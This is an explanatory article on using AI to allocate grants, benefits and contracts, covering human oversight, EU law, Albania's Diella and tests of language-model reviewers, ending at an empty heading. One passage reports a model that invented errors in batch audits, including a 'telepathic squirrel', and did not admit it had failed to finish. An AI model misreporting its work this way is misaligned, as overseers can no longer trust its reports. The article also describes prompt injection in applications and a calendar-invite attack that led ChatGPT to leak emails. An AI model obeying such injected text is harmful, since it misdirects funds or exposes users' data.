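# Human oversight, transparency and model diversity when AI allocates money, places or benefits

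## How an AI comes to share out money, places or benefits

An allocation decision determines which applicants get a scarce good, such as a grant, a university place or a public benefit, or how much each one gets. Committees and officials have long made these decisions by reading applicants' files. Artificial intelligence (AI) models now do some of this work by sorting, grading or ranking applications, or by proposing sums. Older systems apply statistics to fixed fields such as income or age. Newer ones use large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can read an application written in ordinary prose, then return a score with reasons.

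People who worry about handing such decisions to software usually propose some mix of three safeguards. The first is human oversight, which is any arrangement that lets people examine, correct or stop an automated decision. The second is transparency, which means that the institution publishes its procedure so that outsiders can inspect it. The third is model diversity, which means using models whose errors differ. Buying several models does not guarantee diversity, since two products can make the same mistakes.

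### Where in the process a model acts

An application passes through up to five stages, and a model can be used at any of them. Screening removes applications that miss a formal condition, such as a deadline. Scoring grades the rest against criteria such as need or quality. Ranking puts them in order so that a cut-off can be applied. If applicants can receive different sums, a further stage sets the amounts. The final decision, usually a legal act, awards or refuses the money, place or benefit.

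*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) strictly separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In a grant programme, a score is a prediction about an applicant, "fund this one" is a recommendation, the signed award is a decision and the bank transfer is its execution. The distinction is useful because a model can have more influence than its formal role suggests. If a model ranks 20,000 applicants and a panel reads only the top 3,000, the model has in practice rejected the other 17,000, even though only the panel has the power to decide. The effects of screening are even harder to see, because nobody later in the process sees the files it removed.

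Public procurement, in which governments buy goods and works by inviting companies to bid, gives some idea of the stages at which AI models are used today. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites a 2025 mapping by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, which found that 54% of the AI models in procurement supported planning and other work before a tender opens, 31% supported the tendering itself and 4% supported operations. Much of this work does not directly involve choosing a winner. Romania uses AI to search for and retrieve documents, and Brazil uses its Alice system to look for signs of fraud.

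Clerical stages can still matter. Albania's 2024 amendments to its procurement law allow software to freeze and unfreeze a tender automatically in response to complaints. A mistake by the software could let a contract go ahead while a justified complaint is pending. A procurement expert whom Brojka interviewed also suggested that AI could replace verbal grades such as "sufficient" with numbers. That would make bids easier to compare, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as sufficient.

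### An example fund

In an invented example, a fund receives 20,000 applications and makes 2,000 awards of $5,000 each, $10 million in all. A model makes every decision, and 2% of the decisions, or 400, are wrong, meaning that careful people applying the fund's own rules to the full file would have decided differently. A reviewer is a person who checks individual decisions before or after they take effect. At 20 minutes a case, one reviewer would need about 6,700 hours, or roughly four working years, to review all 20,000 applications.

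A fund can truthfully advertise 98% accuracy and still misdirect a tenth of its budget, partly because most applicants were going to be refused anyway. Suppose that exactly 2,000 of 20,000 applicants deserve an award and that the fund makes 2,000 awards. Each award to the wrong applicant displaces a right one, so the 400 errors are 200 undeserved awards and 200 undeserved refusals. Only one refusal in ninety is wrong, but one award in ten is, which misdirects $1 million of the $10 million.

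### Where the person stands

People can have three roles in such a system, which practitioners often call human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. These labels are imprecise, so it is easier to describe what the person does.

A person may approve each decision before it takes effect, which allows mistakes to be stopped in time. In the example fund, this takes the full 6,700 hours if the reviewer properly reads every file, so reviewers will be tempted to read less. A panel that approves 2,000 awards in a four-hour meeting spends about seven seconds on each. Even reviewers with more time may accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

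A person may instead monitor the system, whose decisions take effect unless somebody intervenes. The monitor watches alerts, complaints and the results of spot checks, in which people closely examine a small, chosen part of the outputs. This takes far fewer hours, but the monitor finds only the errors that these sources reveal. An applicant who is wrongly refused and never complains gives the monitor no reason to open the file. Some corrections will also come after the money has been paid out.

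People may instead set the criteria and budget in advance, let the system run, and then audit totals such as awards by region or refusals by age group. These audits can reveal patterns that no single file would show, such as approvals halving in one district after a software update, but they are a poor way to find individuals who were harmed. If the example fund's 400 errors fall evenly across regions and groups, the totals will look normal even though 200 people have each lost $5,000.

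Institutions can combine these arrangements. A benefits office might have staff approve every refusal but only monitor the approvals. The time a reviewer has for each case, the material on their screen and their power to change the outcome are better evidence of their actual role than the official description of the arrangement.

### Four dangers

It helps to separate the things that can go wrong, because a safeguard against one of them may do nothing about another.

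The simplest cause of a wrong allocation is unintended error, such as when the model misreads a budget table or mistakes a joint application for a duplicate. If such mistakes are random, rechecking a sample of files gives a fair estimate of how common they are.

Unfair error falls more heavily on some people than on others. It can also happen without anyone intending it. Brojka points out that a procurement model trained on a narrow set of past cases may disadvantage certain bidders, such as small and medium-sized firms. Brojka also notes that public bodies in the Netherlands and other EU countries used AI to filter eligibility for social aid, with discriminatory results. The overall error rate may not show this unfairness at all. Two funds may each make 400 mistakes, with one fund's mistakes spread at random and the other's falling mostly on applicants writing in a second language.

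Manipulation by applicants differs from both because the applicant is trying to cause the mistake. An applicant can study what earns a high score and tailor the application to it, or hide instructions to the model in a document, a technique called prompt injection. Applicants also learn from one another. A fund that measured its error rate before anyone had a reason to manipulate the model therefore knows little about the rate afterwards.

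The remaining danger is control by whoever runs or updates the model. That person or agency picks the training data, writes the instructions, sets the cut-off and decides when a new version replaces the old one. A dishonest operator can favour a friend without handling an individual file. Past dishonesty can also affect the model through its training data. If earlier officials steered contracts to favoured firms, Brojka argues, a model trained on those awards will prefer the same firms and will "help legitimize the process". A technician may find no fault in such a model, because it accurately reproduces the corrupt examples it was given.

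### Buterin's warning

In September 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, wrote on X that naive "AI governance" is a bad idea. If an AI allocates funding for contributions, he wrote, "people WILL put a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever the model might read it. A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to ignore its rules.

Richardson (2025), in *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against 'Naive AI Governance,' Pushes for This Market-Driven Alternative*, traces the post to a demonstration by Eito Miyamura, co-founder of a company called EdisonWatch. According to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*, the attacker needed only the victim's email address to send a calendar invitation containing hidden commands. When the victim asked ChatGPT to check the calendar, the chatbot read the commands and could then search the victim's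 private emails and leak them. The feature required manual confirmation, but Miyamura doubted this would help much because ordinary people tire of deciding and press "confirm" automatically. A grant application poses a similar risk because it is also text from a stranger who stands to gain from what the model does with it.

Buterin's alternative is what he calls info finance. The institution opens a market to which anyone can contribute a model, instead of building one chosen model into the system. Anyone can trigger a spot check, in which a human jury evaluates the models' outputs. The jury judges a few cases, and its judgments serve to grade or correct outputs on many. A related scheme, which Buterin calls distilled human judgement, uses the jury's answers to choose or blend the models that answer everything else. Buterin argued that an open market is "inherently more robust", as Richardson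 quotes him, because it supplies model diversity in real time and gives both the people who submit models and outside speculators a financial motive to spot problems and correct them quickly.

These are arguments about incentives, and the post included no trial to support them. The replies that ForkLog collected contain at least two serious points. One user proposed constraining the AI with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that enforce fixed rules. Such a rule could cap every award at $5,000 so that no applicant could take all the money, but it would not stop the wrong applicant from getting $5,000.

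Sreeram Kannan, the founder of EigenLayer, a project built on Ethereum, expected developers to solve jailbreaks fairly soon, but he doubted whether a market can work at all for deciding what most deserves funding, because that question may have no correct answer even in hindsight. This objection is stronger for some allocations than for others. A jury can look up whether a household's income falls below a threshold, but whether one piece of public software deserves more than another is largely a matter of judgment, so the jury's verdict becomes the standard. Models in the market would then compete to predict the jury, and the result could be no better than the jurors' judgment.

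### Diella, Albania's AI "minister"

Two days before Buterin's post, the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included a computer-generated minister named Diella. Dawn's *Albania names AI generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025) reported the promise that Diella would take over all decisions on public tenders and make them "100-percent corruption-free". Taken literally, that would have given a model the final decision on a state's purchases.

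Diella's record so far is much more modest. It began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal. By that September it had helped to issue 36,600 digital documents and provided nearly 1,000 services, according to official figures in Dawn. In February 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described Diella as technically still a chatbot and quoted an IT expert who knew of no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In May, Brojka understood that the state's information agency, AKSHI, would buy a different AI system for procurement, and considered the prime minister's announcements close to public relations. In August, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026) still described Diella's role in evaluating tenders as a future one, with the details yet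 to come.

Some accounts credit Diella with more. Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, a summary of a New York Times article, cites a German Council on Foreign Relations analysis which found that the AI ministry had already made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. In a speech published by the Albanian Government Council of Ministers, Rama said that moving all procurement to AI was at an advanced stage. Both claims are hard to reconcile with other government publications, which indicate that Diella has not decided any tenders. In a 2026 speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the state was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system and that Diella was still in preparation. The same agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reported that the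 economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year.

Rama has also scaled back the original plan. According to the Council of Ministers page, he now says the responsible commission will make the final decision using information from Diella, and he promises that every step will be open to audit. People would therefore approve each decision again. Diella is to collect data on bidders from more than 40 public registries, so companies will no longer submit their own paperwork. This should reduce the opportunities to use forged or altered documents.

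It does less about the people who run the system. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, and have charged its director and deputy director. IntelliNews reported that there had been no indictments by August 2026 and that the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. Even if its members are honest, a commission that works from a digital file depends on whoever assembles the file.

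## What the law asks of the human overseer

In the European Union, two laws set most of the duties of an institution that uses software to share out money, places or benefits. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to the harm their use could do. The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals rights over what others do with their personal data. The AI Act's rules on human oversight mainly require that people be able to supervise the system, while the GDPR's depend on whether a person or a machine made the decision, so an institution can comply with one law and still breach the other.

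### Which allocation systems count as high-risk

The AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview mentions software that may determine access to education, software that sorts job applicants' CVs, and some systems that control access to essential services, such as credit scoring. Point 5(a) of Annex III covers systems that evaluate whether a person is eligible for essential public assistance.

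An AI system can be high-risk even when an official makes the final decision. The high-risk examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include a system that recommends to a case handler whether someone should get unemployment benefit, one that ranks applicants for social housing, and one that sets priorities for scarce hours of home care. A tool that only flags sickness-benefit claims for a person to investigate is also high-risk, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment.

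Point 5(a) does not cover systems that assess only companies' claims for reimbursement, or tools that only route an application to the right office. Classification therefore depends heavily on the purpose of the money. The example fund's model would be high-risk if its $5,000 awards were income support for poor households, but not if they were grants to firms for new machinery. It would probably not be high-risk for grants to artists or programmers either, since few people would call them essential public assistance. Annex III does not list public procurement, so the work planned for Diella would not be high-risk on this ground even in a member state.

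Listed systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task are also exempt. The Commission's examples include translating an application and summarising medical reports, provided that the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. That condition is hard to keep, because a case handler with a good summary has little reason to open the report, and if nobody opens it, the decision relies on the summary instead. *High risk AI systems*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, adds that the exemption is never available to a listed system that profiles individuals, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate or predict something about them, as most models that score people do.

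The European Commission's examples are guidance, and the courts make the final decision on how to interpret the law. The Commission gives a fuller account in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which were open for public comment until 23 June 2026, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026).

### What the overseer must be able to do

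Article 14 requires high-risk systems to have a design that lets people oversee them effectively while they are in use. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to this work must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and notice when it malfunctions;
2. stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
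3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 does not require anyone to read every application. An office could comply by having staff approve each refusal or only monitor the system, as long as the arrangement suits the risks, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. The article requires a second opinion only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It does not require a second opinion before an office refuses a family housing. It also sets no minimum time per case or minimum share of errors that overseers must find.

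Pressing the stop button on a benefits system can leave tenants without money for rent, whereas switching off a faulty machine tool usually makes it safe. An agency therefore has to decide beforehand what happens after a halt. For example, existing payments could continue while staff handle new claims by hand.

### Who owes which duty

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. Article 14 is chiefly addressed to the provider. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties, mainly to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. A junior clerk who needs a manager's signature to depart from the model's score arguably lacks that authority.

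The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide their case. Public authorities may not use a system missing from the EU's database of high-risk systems.

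Deployers must keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A fund that runs one round a year and keeps its logs for only six months could delete the record of one round before the next opens. It would then have little to consult if a rejected applicant came back with evidence of a mistake.

A deployer can become a provider without intending to. Under Article 25, an agency that instructs a general-purpose chatbot to score benefit claims has turned it into a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The original supplier must then share technical documents and known limitations and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk system. An agency should therefore read the chatbot's terms before using it this way, since it may take on all the provider's duties with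 no right to the supplier's help.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The new date covers Articles 14 and 26. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service updated in October 2026, gives the same date.

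One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A system that conforms to a published standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. An agency that buys a system today therefore has no official standard for human oversight.

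The Act will apply to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This grace period covers the type and model of the product, so a supplier that sold one copy before the 2027 date can keep selling identical copies. For example, a private college could buy one of these copies in 2029 and lawfully use it for admissions without meeting Article 14.

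Since February 2025, the Act has required providers and deployers to attend to their staff's understanding of AI, but the Omnibus softened this duty. They must now take measures to support that understanding but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. The Omnibus also lets deployers process sensitive data, under strict conditions, to look for bias. A benefits agency could use health records to check whether its model wrongly refuses disabled applicants more often than others. The regulation permits such checks but explicitly does not require them.

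### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The GDPR already applies in full. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the institution relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards.

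Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so on a literal reading an institution could avoid it by having an official press "approve" after every score. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. When she asked how her score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that it merely supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

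The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges worried that applicants would otherwise have nobody to hold to account, because the lender makes the formal decision but cannot explain the score, and SCHUFA, which can explain it, says it decides nothing.

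If a ministry buys "need scores" from a contractor and its officials refuse nearly everyone below 60, then by the same reasoning the contractor's score is the decision, even though an official signs the refusal. A panel that reads only the top of a model's ranking is in an even weaker position, because no person has considered the rest. The court did not say how often officials must follow a score before they count as drawing strongly on it, so cases where they follow it only some of the time remain uncertain.

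The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, would resolve that uncertainty in the applicant's favour. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is acting on its own and apply effective oversight to it. The paper disclaims any legal interpretation, but its definitions of meaningful and effective oversight are useful, and both require more than a person's presence. Oversight is meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the decisions, and effective if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm.

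In one of the paper's examples, about places in education, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS also warns against assuming that a system will refer unusual cases to a person. It will do so only if its designers have built in a rule, such as one that alerts an official when a benefits applicant's declared income conflicts with the records.

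### Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that generally allow significant automated decisions if the institution informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The new provisions treat a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so having someone approve it without real review does not exempt the institution from these rules.

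The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies follow instructions from the White House budget office, whose memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. This category includes systems that agencies use as the main basis for decisions about access to government services. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, trained operators, human oversight and a way to appeal. The memorandum does not bind states, cities or private foundations, which follow their own rules and any applicable state law.

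### Green's two objections

All of these rules assume that a person can do the job. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts on how people should oversee algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, as the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Ten of the 41 concern two controversial American risk-scoring tools, so the figures are not representative of the world's policies, but the paper's argument does not depend on them.

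Green first objects that people cannot perform the task these policies assign to them. The experiments described in a later section mostly find that people struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad and often override it in the wrong cases. Explanations do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong answers. Green argues that this should be expected, since an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes. But Green also cites a study of child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

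The second objection is that requiring human oversight makes a flawed system look safe and lets the people in charge blame the person at the screen when something goes wrong. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to inform what help each job seeker should get, and praised its objectivity and precision. When critics pointed out the algorithm's limits, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

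Research on public attitudes supports this second objection. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review for general readers, finds strong evidence that people are more willing to accept an AI system when a human is involved, and much weaker evidence that the human makes the system safer. Patients may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the doctor could not check it.

Green would make agencies justify a system before they use it. In the first of two stages, the agency reports on whether an algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous, open tests. Checking whether a household's income is below a limit needs little judgment, so a well-tested system could do most of the checking. Deciding which of two community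 projects deserves money needs a lot, so Green would leave that decision to people unless research showed that the algorithm improved their choices. If people are to oversee the system, the agency must show by experiment that they can, first with members of the public and then with its own staff, and must plan to keep monitoring them.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse permission. Green bases this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. This would rightly put responsibility on the officials who choose the system. But a vote is a weaker test of fairness, because voters might approve a fraud detector whose mistakes fall on an unpopular minority. Much therefore depends on how honest and thorough the first report is.

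### Can the duty be made specific?

A defender of human oversight can reply that Green's evidence counts against vague duties. The In-Mind article takes roughly this view. It calls Article 14 "at best, empirically naïve" but would keep human oversight, provided that institutions first decide what the overseer is for and then design the software, training and working conditions to suit. Catching errors, explaining outcomes and hearing objections are different jobs. Regulators have begun to fill in some of the detail. For example, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. Green also accepts that some designs help, such as making reviewers record their own judgment before they see the algorithm's.

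A specific duty for the example fund might require reviewers to read all 2,000 proposed awards and catch at least 70% of the wrong ones (the catch rate). With 200 undeserved awards, they would stop 140 and let 60 through, which would cost $300,000. The duty would also need a figure for deserved awards wrongly cancelled, because at a rate of 5%, 90 of the 1,800 deserving applicants would lose their money. An agency can measure both rates before it starts, and Green's proposal requires similar evidence. The reply and the proposal differ mainly over what should happen if the agency has no such evidence, in which case Green would not let it use the system.

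The AI Act's provision on automation bias falls far short of such a duty. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it requires only that providers enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias. Yet the causes of the bias include fatigue, workload, training and whether reviewers must answer for their decisions, and the deployer controls most of these. A provider can design the screen carefully and write a clear warning, but it cannot stop an agency from giving each reviewer 300 files a day. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat their duty as merely one of notification. A banner reading "Beware of automation bias" might then be enough, although Green reports that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

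Enforcement is harder still, because a regulator would have to show that the bias had occurred. One wrong approval proves little, since careful reviewers also make mistakes. For many decisions nobody knows the right answer, so the reviewer's accuracy can't be measured. Agreement rates are also weak evidence. In the example fund, a perfect reviewer of all 20,000 decisions would agree with the model 98% of the time, and one who approved everything unread would agree 100%. If regulators treated high agreement as a sign of rubber-stamping, reviewers could protect themselves by overturning a few good decisions at random.

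Providers might also overcorrect by designing systems that encourage reviewers to doubt sound advice, which would harm applicants whose correct results the reviewers then reverse. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the coming technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that providers and deployers be held jointly accountable. Until such standards exist, a deployer that wants to prove its reviewers are paying attention will have to test them itself, using cases whose right answers it already knows.

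## Testing a model before it ranks applicants

Before any money depends on the model, a fund can gather much of the evidence that Green asks for. The easiest test, and a sensible first one, is to run the model on old applications and compare its results with the experts' decisions. The fund can then damage some applications to check whether their scores fall, change details that should make no difference, and compare results across groups of applicants. The order matters because a model that gives everyone the same score would look perfectly stable and fair in the last two tests. The fund should test the exact version, instructions and cut-off it plans to use, since changing any of them can change the results.

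### Agreement with past decisions

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The funder required models that work offline, so the researchers used DeepSeek R1 32B, Qwen 3 32B and four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The models tended to score generously and bunch their scores together, so the researchers compared rankings instead, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers, while the reviewers' correlation with each other was 0.24.

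Given two applications, Gemma would pick the one with the higher average reviewer score only 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worse against members of the funding panels, with a correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panellists. But panellists saw the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably explains some of their agreement. The models also received only two sections of each application, so the test may understate what they can do.

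Noise in the reviewers' scores limits how closely any model can match them. If each score is the application's true quality plus an independent random error, a correlation of 0.24 between reviewers implies that even a perfect judge of quality would have a correlation of only about 0.49 (the square root of 0.24) with any one reviewer. For Gemma's 0.19, 0.49 is therefore a better benchmark than 1.

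This much noise is normal. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found that reviewers' stable tendencies explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing a few eccentric reviewers would help little. They calculate from earlier studies of single reviewers' reliability that a fund would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to reach the usual standard for good reliability. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which two separate committees reviewed the same papers. Each time, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

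Adding reviewers reduces random noise but doesn't remove a bias they share. If the biases of *k* reviewers have variance σ² and correlation ρ, Arbuzov gives the variance of their average bias as σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*). Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term. With twelve reviewers, averaging cuts random noise to 29% of one person's, so the panel is much more consistent. But if their biases have a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces bias only about as much as 1.1 independent reviewers would, so the panel is hardly any fairer.

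When a model is tested against past reviewers' scores, sharing the reviewers' bias improves its result. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, tested models on Swedish medical fellowship proposals from 1994 and found a correlation of at most 0.33 with the reviewers' average scores. In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold showed that these reviewers had rated women below equally productive men, so a model that agreed with them perfectly would have repeated the discrimination.

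The test can still reveal gross failures, and the individual disagreements are more useful than the overall figure. A fund can give a sample of the disagreements to new reviewers who do not know which decision came from the model. If the new reviewers usually agree with the model, the old decisions were probably at fault.

### Good applications lost in screening

The overall agreement rate also does not show which kind of mistake the model makes. In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) tested two automated screens on 959 proposals to an Indian national programme. A committee had sent 323 of them on to expert review and rejected 636. One screen was an unnamed language model, and the other looked for keywords that people had chosen to match the programme's priorities.

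| | Language model | Keyword screen |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the committee | 72% | 81% |
| Selected proposals wrongly removed (of 323) | 175 | 68 |
| Rejected proposals let through (of 636) | 96 | 115 |

An agreement rate of 72% is only six points higher than the 66% a screen would have scored by rejecting every proposal. The language model removed more than half of the proposals the committee wanted. Nagarajappa and colleagues point out that removing a good proposal is a more serious mistake than passing a weak one, because experts can still reject the weak proposal, but nobody will read the good one. In the example fund, a screen that made this mistake at the same rate would remove about 1,080 of the 2,000 deserving applicants before anyone assessed them. The keyword screen would remove about 420.

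These results do not show that keywords are generally better than language models. The researchers gave the language model only the proposals' objectives, along with strict, fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain phrases. The committee surely made mistakes too, but the researchers judged both screens against its decisions, so its mistakes alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Because the model is unnamed, nobody can check whether its successors do better. A fund that repeats the comparison should write its keyword list before looking at the decisions it will test on, or the list may fit only those decisions.

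A safer way to screen is to loosen the cut-off until the model removes almost no good applications, then measure how much reading the model still saves. Thelwall and colleagues describe how the Spanish foundation "la Caixa" uses language models to find proposals with little chance of success and has people quickly check the rejections.

### Flaws introduced on purpose

If testers damage an application themselves, they know what is wrong with it and do not need experts to agree on its flaws. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) did this with six real proposals to EPSRC, Britain's engineering and physical sciences funder. They used 42 kinds of damage, such as inflating budgets, compressing timetables, removing key staff and deleting explanations of acronyms. For some tests they instead changed the funder's call so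 that the proposal no longer fitted it. The reviewer was GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model they could run on their own hardware. Three other models judged by majority vote whether each review had criticised the flaw.

The reviews caught 21.2% of the flaws. They did best when the proposal no longer matched the call (41%) and worst on unclear writing (6%), and they missed every change to acronyms. Thorne and colleagues suggest that language models fill in missing explanations from context, which is harmful in a reviewer, though helpful in a chatbot. The reviews also missed most damage to the team's competence, such as the removal of key people.

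The model found 29% of the flaws when it read related sections of a proposal together, but only 17% when it read the whole proposal at once. A more expensive "council", in which the model played five characters such as a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, also found 17%. A fund could try the section method cheaply, although six proposals from one computer science department are too few to show that the method works everywhere.

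The study did not measure how many of these flaws people would have found, and people can be very bad at finding flaws too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

Newer models have done much better on research papers, which are the closest available comparison. Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* GPT-5.5 found 71 of them, Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 42. But *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems on 115 other papers with one error each, and the best system found 27% of the errors. Three systems built on the large Qwen3.5-397B model found 15% to 21%. Scores depend heavily on the choice of errors, and Litvak had to replace his first set because the models found them too easily. A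 fund should therefore test a model on the kinds of mistakes that have cost it money before, rather than rely on a published score.

Every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven errors, all of which he had made by deleting information. In a funding application, the equivalent might be a missing equipment quote or statement about other funding. Ordinary software can check whether a required field or document is present, so there is little reason to use a language model for this.

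Testers also need to count false alarms, because a model that flags everything will catch every flaw. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of those that didn't identify the inserted flaws were justified. A fund can also run the undamaged originals through the model and check that the score falls only when the flaw is present. If the model mentions a flaw but doesn't change the score, the flaw has no effect on the ranking. At GPT-5.5's cost of 30 cents a paper, running 1,000 damaged applications would cost about $300, far less than paying people to write realistic flaws.

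### Changing details that should not matter

The simplest check of stability is to give the model the same application twice. When Thorne and colleagues did this repeatedly, only 14% of the variation in scores for whole proposals reflected real differences between the versions. Most of the rest was noise from one run to the next. Reading the proposals section by section raised the figure to 50%, while the figure for the council was 11%.

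To express this as a number that applicants would understand, staff at the example fund could run the model twice on all 20,000 applications and count how many of the 2,000 awards go to different people. If 300 do, then 300 people would get $5,000 only because of which run the fund used. Averaging several runs reduces this element of chance, but it doesn't correct a consistent bias, such as one toward longer answers.

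The fund can then change the applicant's name or university, the file format, or the order in which the model reads the applications. Alharbi (*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, 2026) changed the authors' affiliations on papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and had two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review them. Qwen's average score was 7.43 with no names, 7.44 with prestigious universities and 7.38 with obscure ones. Pixtral's scores also barely changed.

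The models' equal treatment of famous and obscure universities is less impressive given that they barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. Working from text alone, both models gave average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 to every group of papers, including clear rejections, while human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. They found only 12% of the errors that Alharbi had inserted, or 22% when told to check for inconsistencies.

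The number of applications in each request can also greatly affect a model's results, though it should not. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model found 50% of inserted errors when it read documents one at a time and 2.8% when it read them in large batches. It invented errors, including a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the documents, rather than report that it had failed to finish the job. A fund that tests its model on single files and then submits applications by the hundred to save money has not tested the model under the conditions in which it is used.

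### Differences between groups

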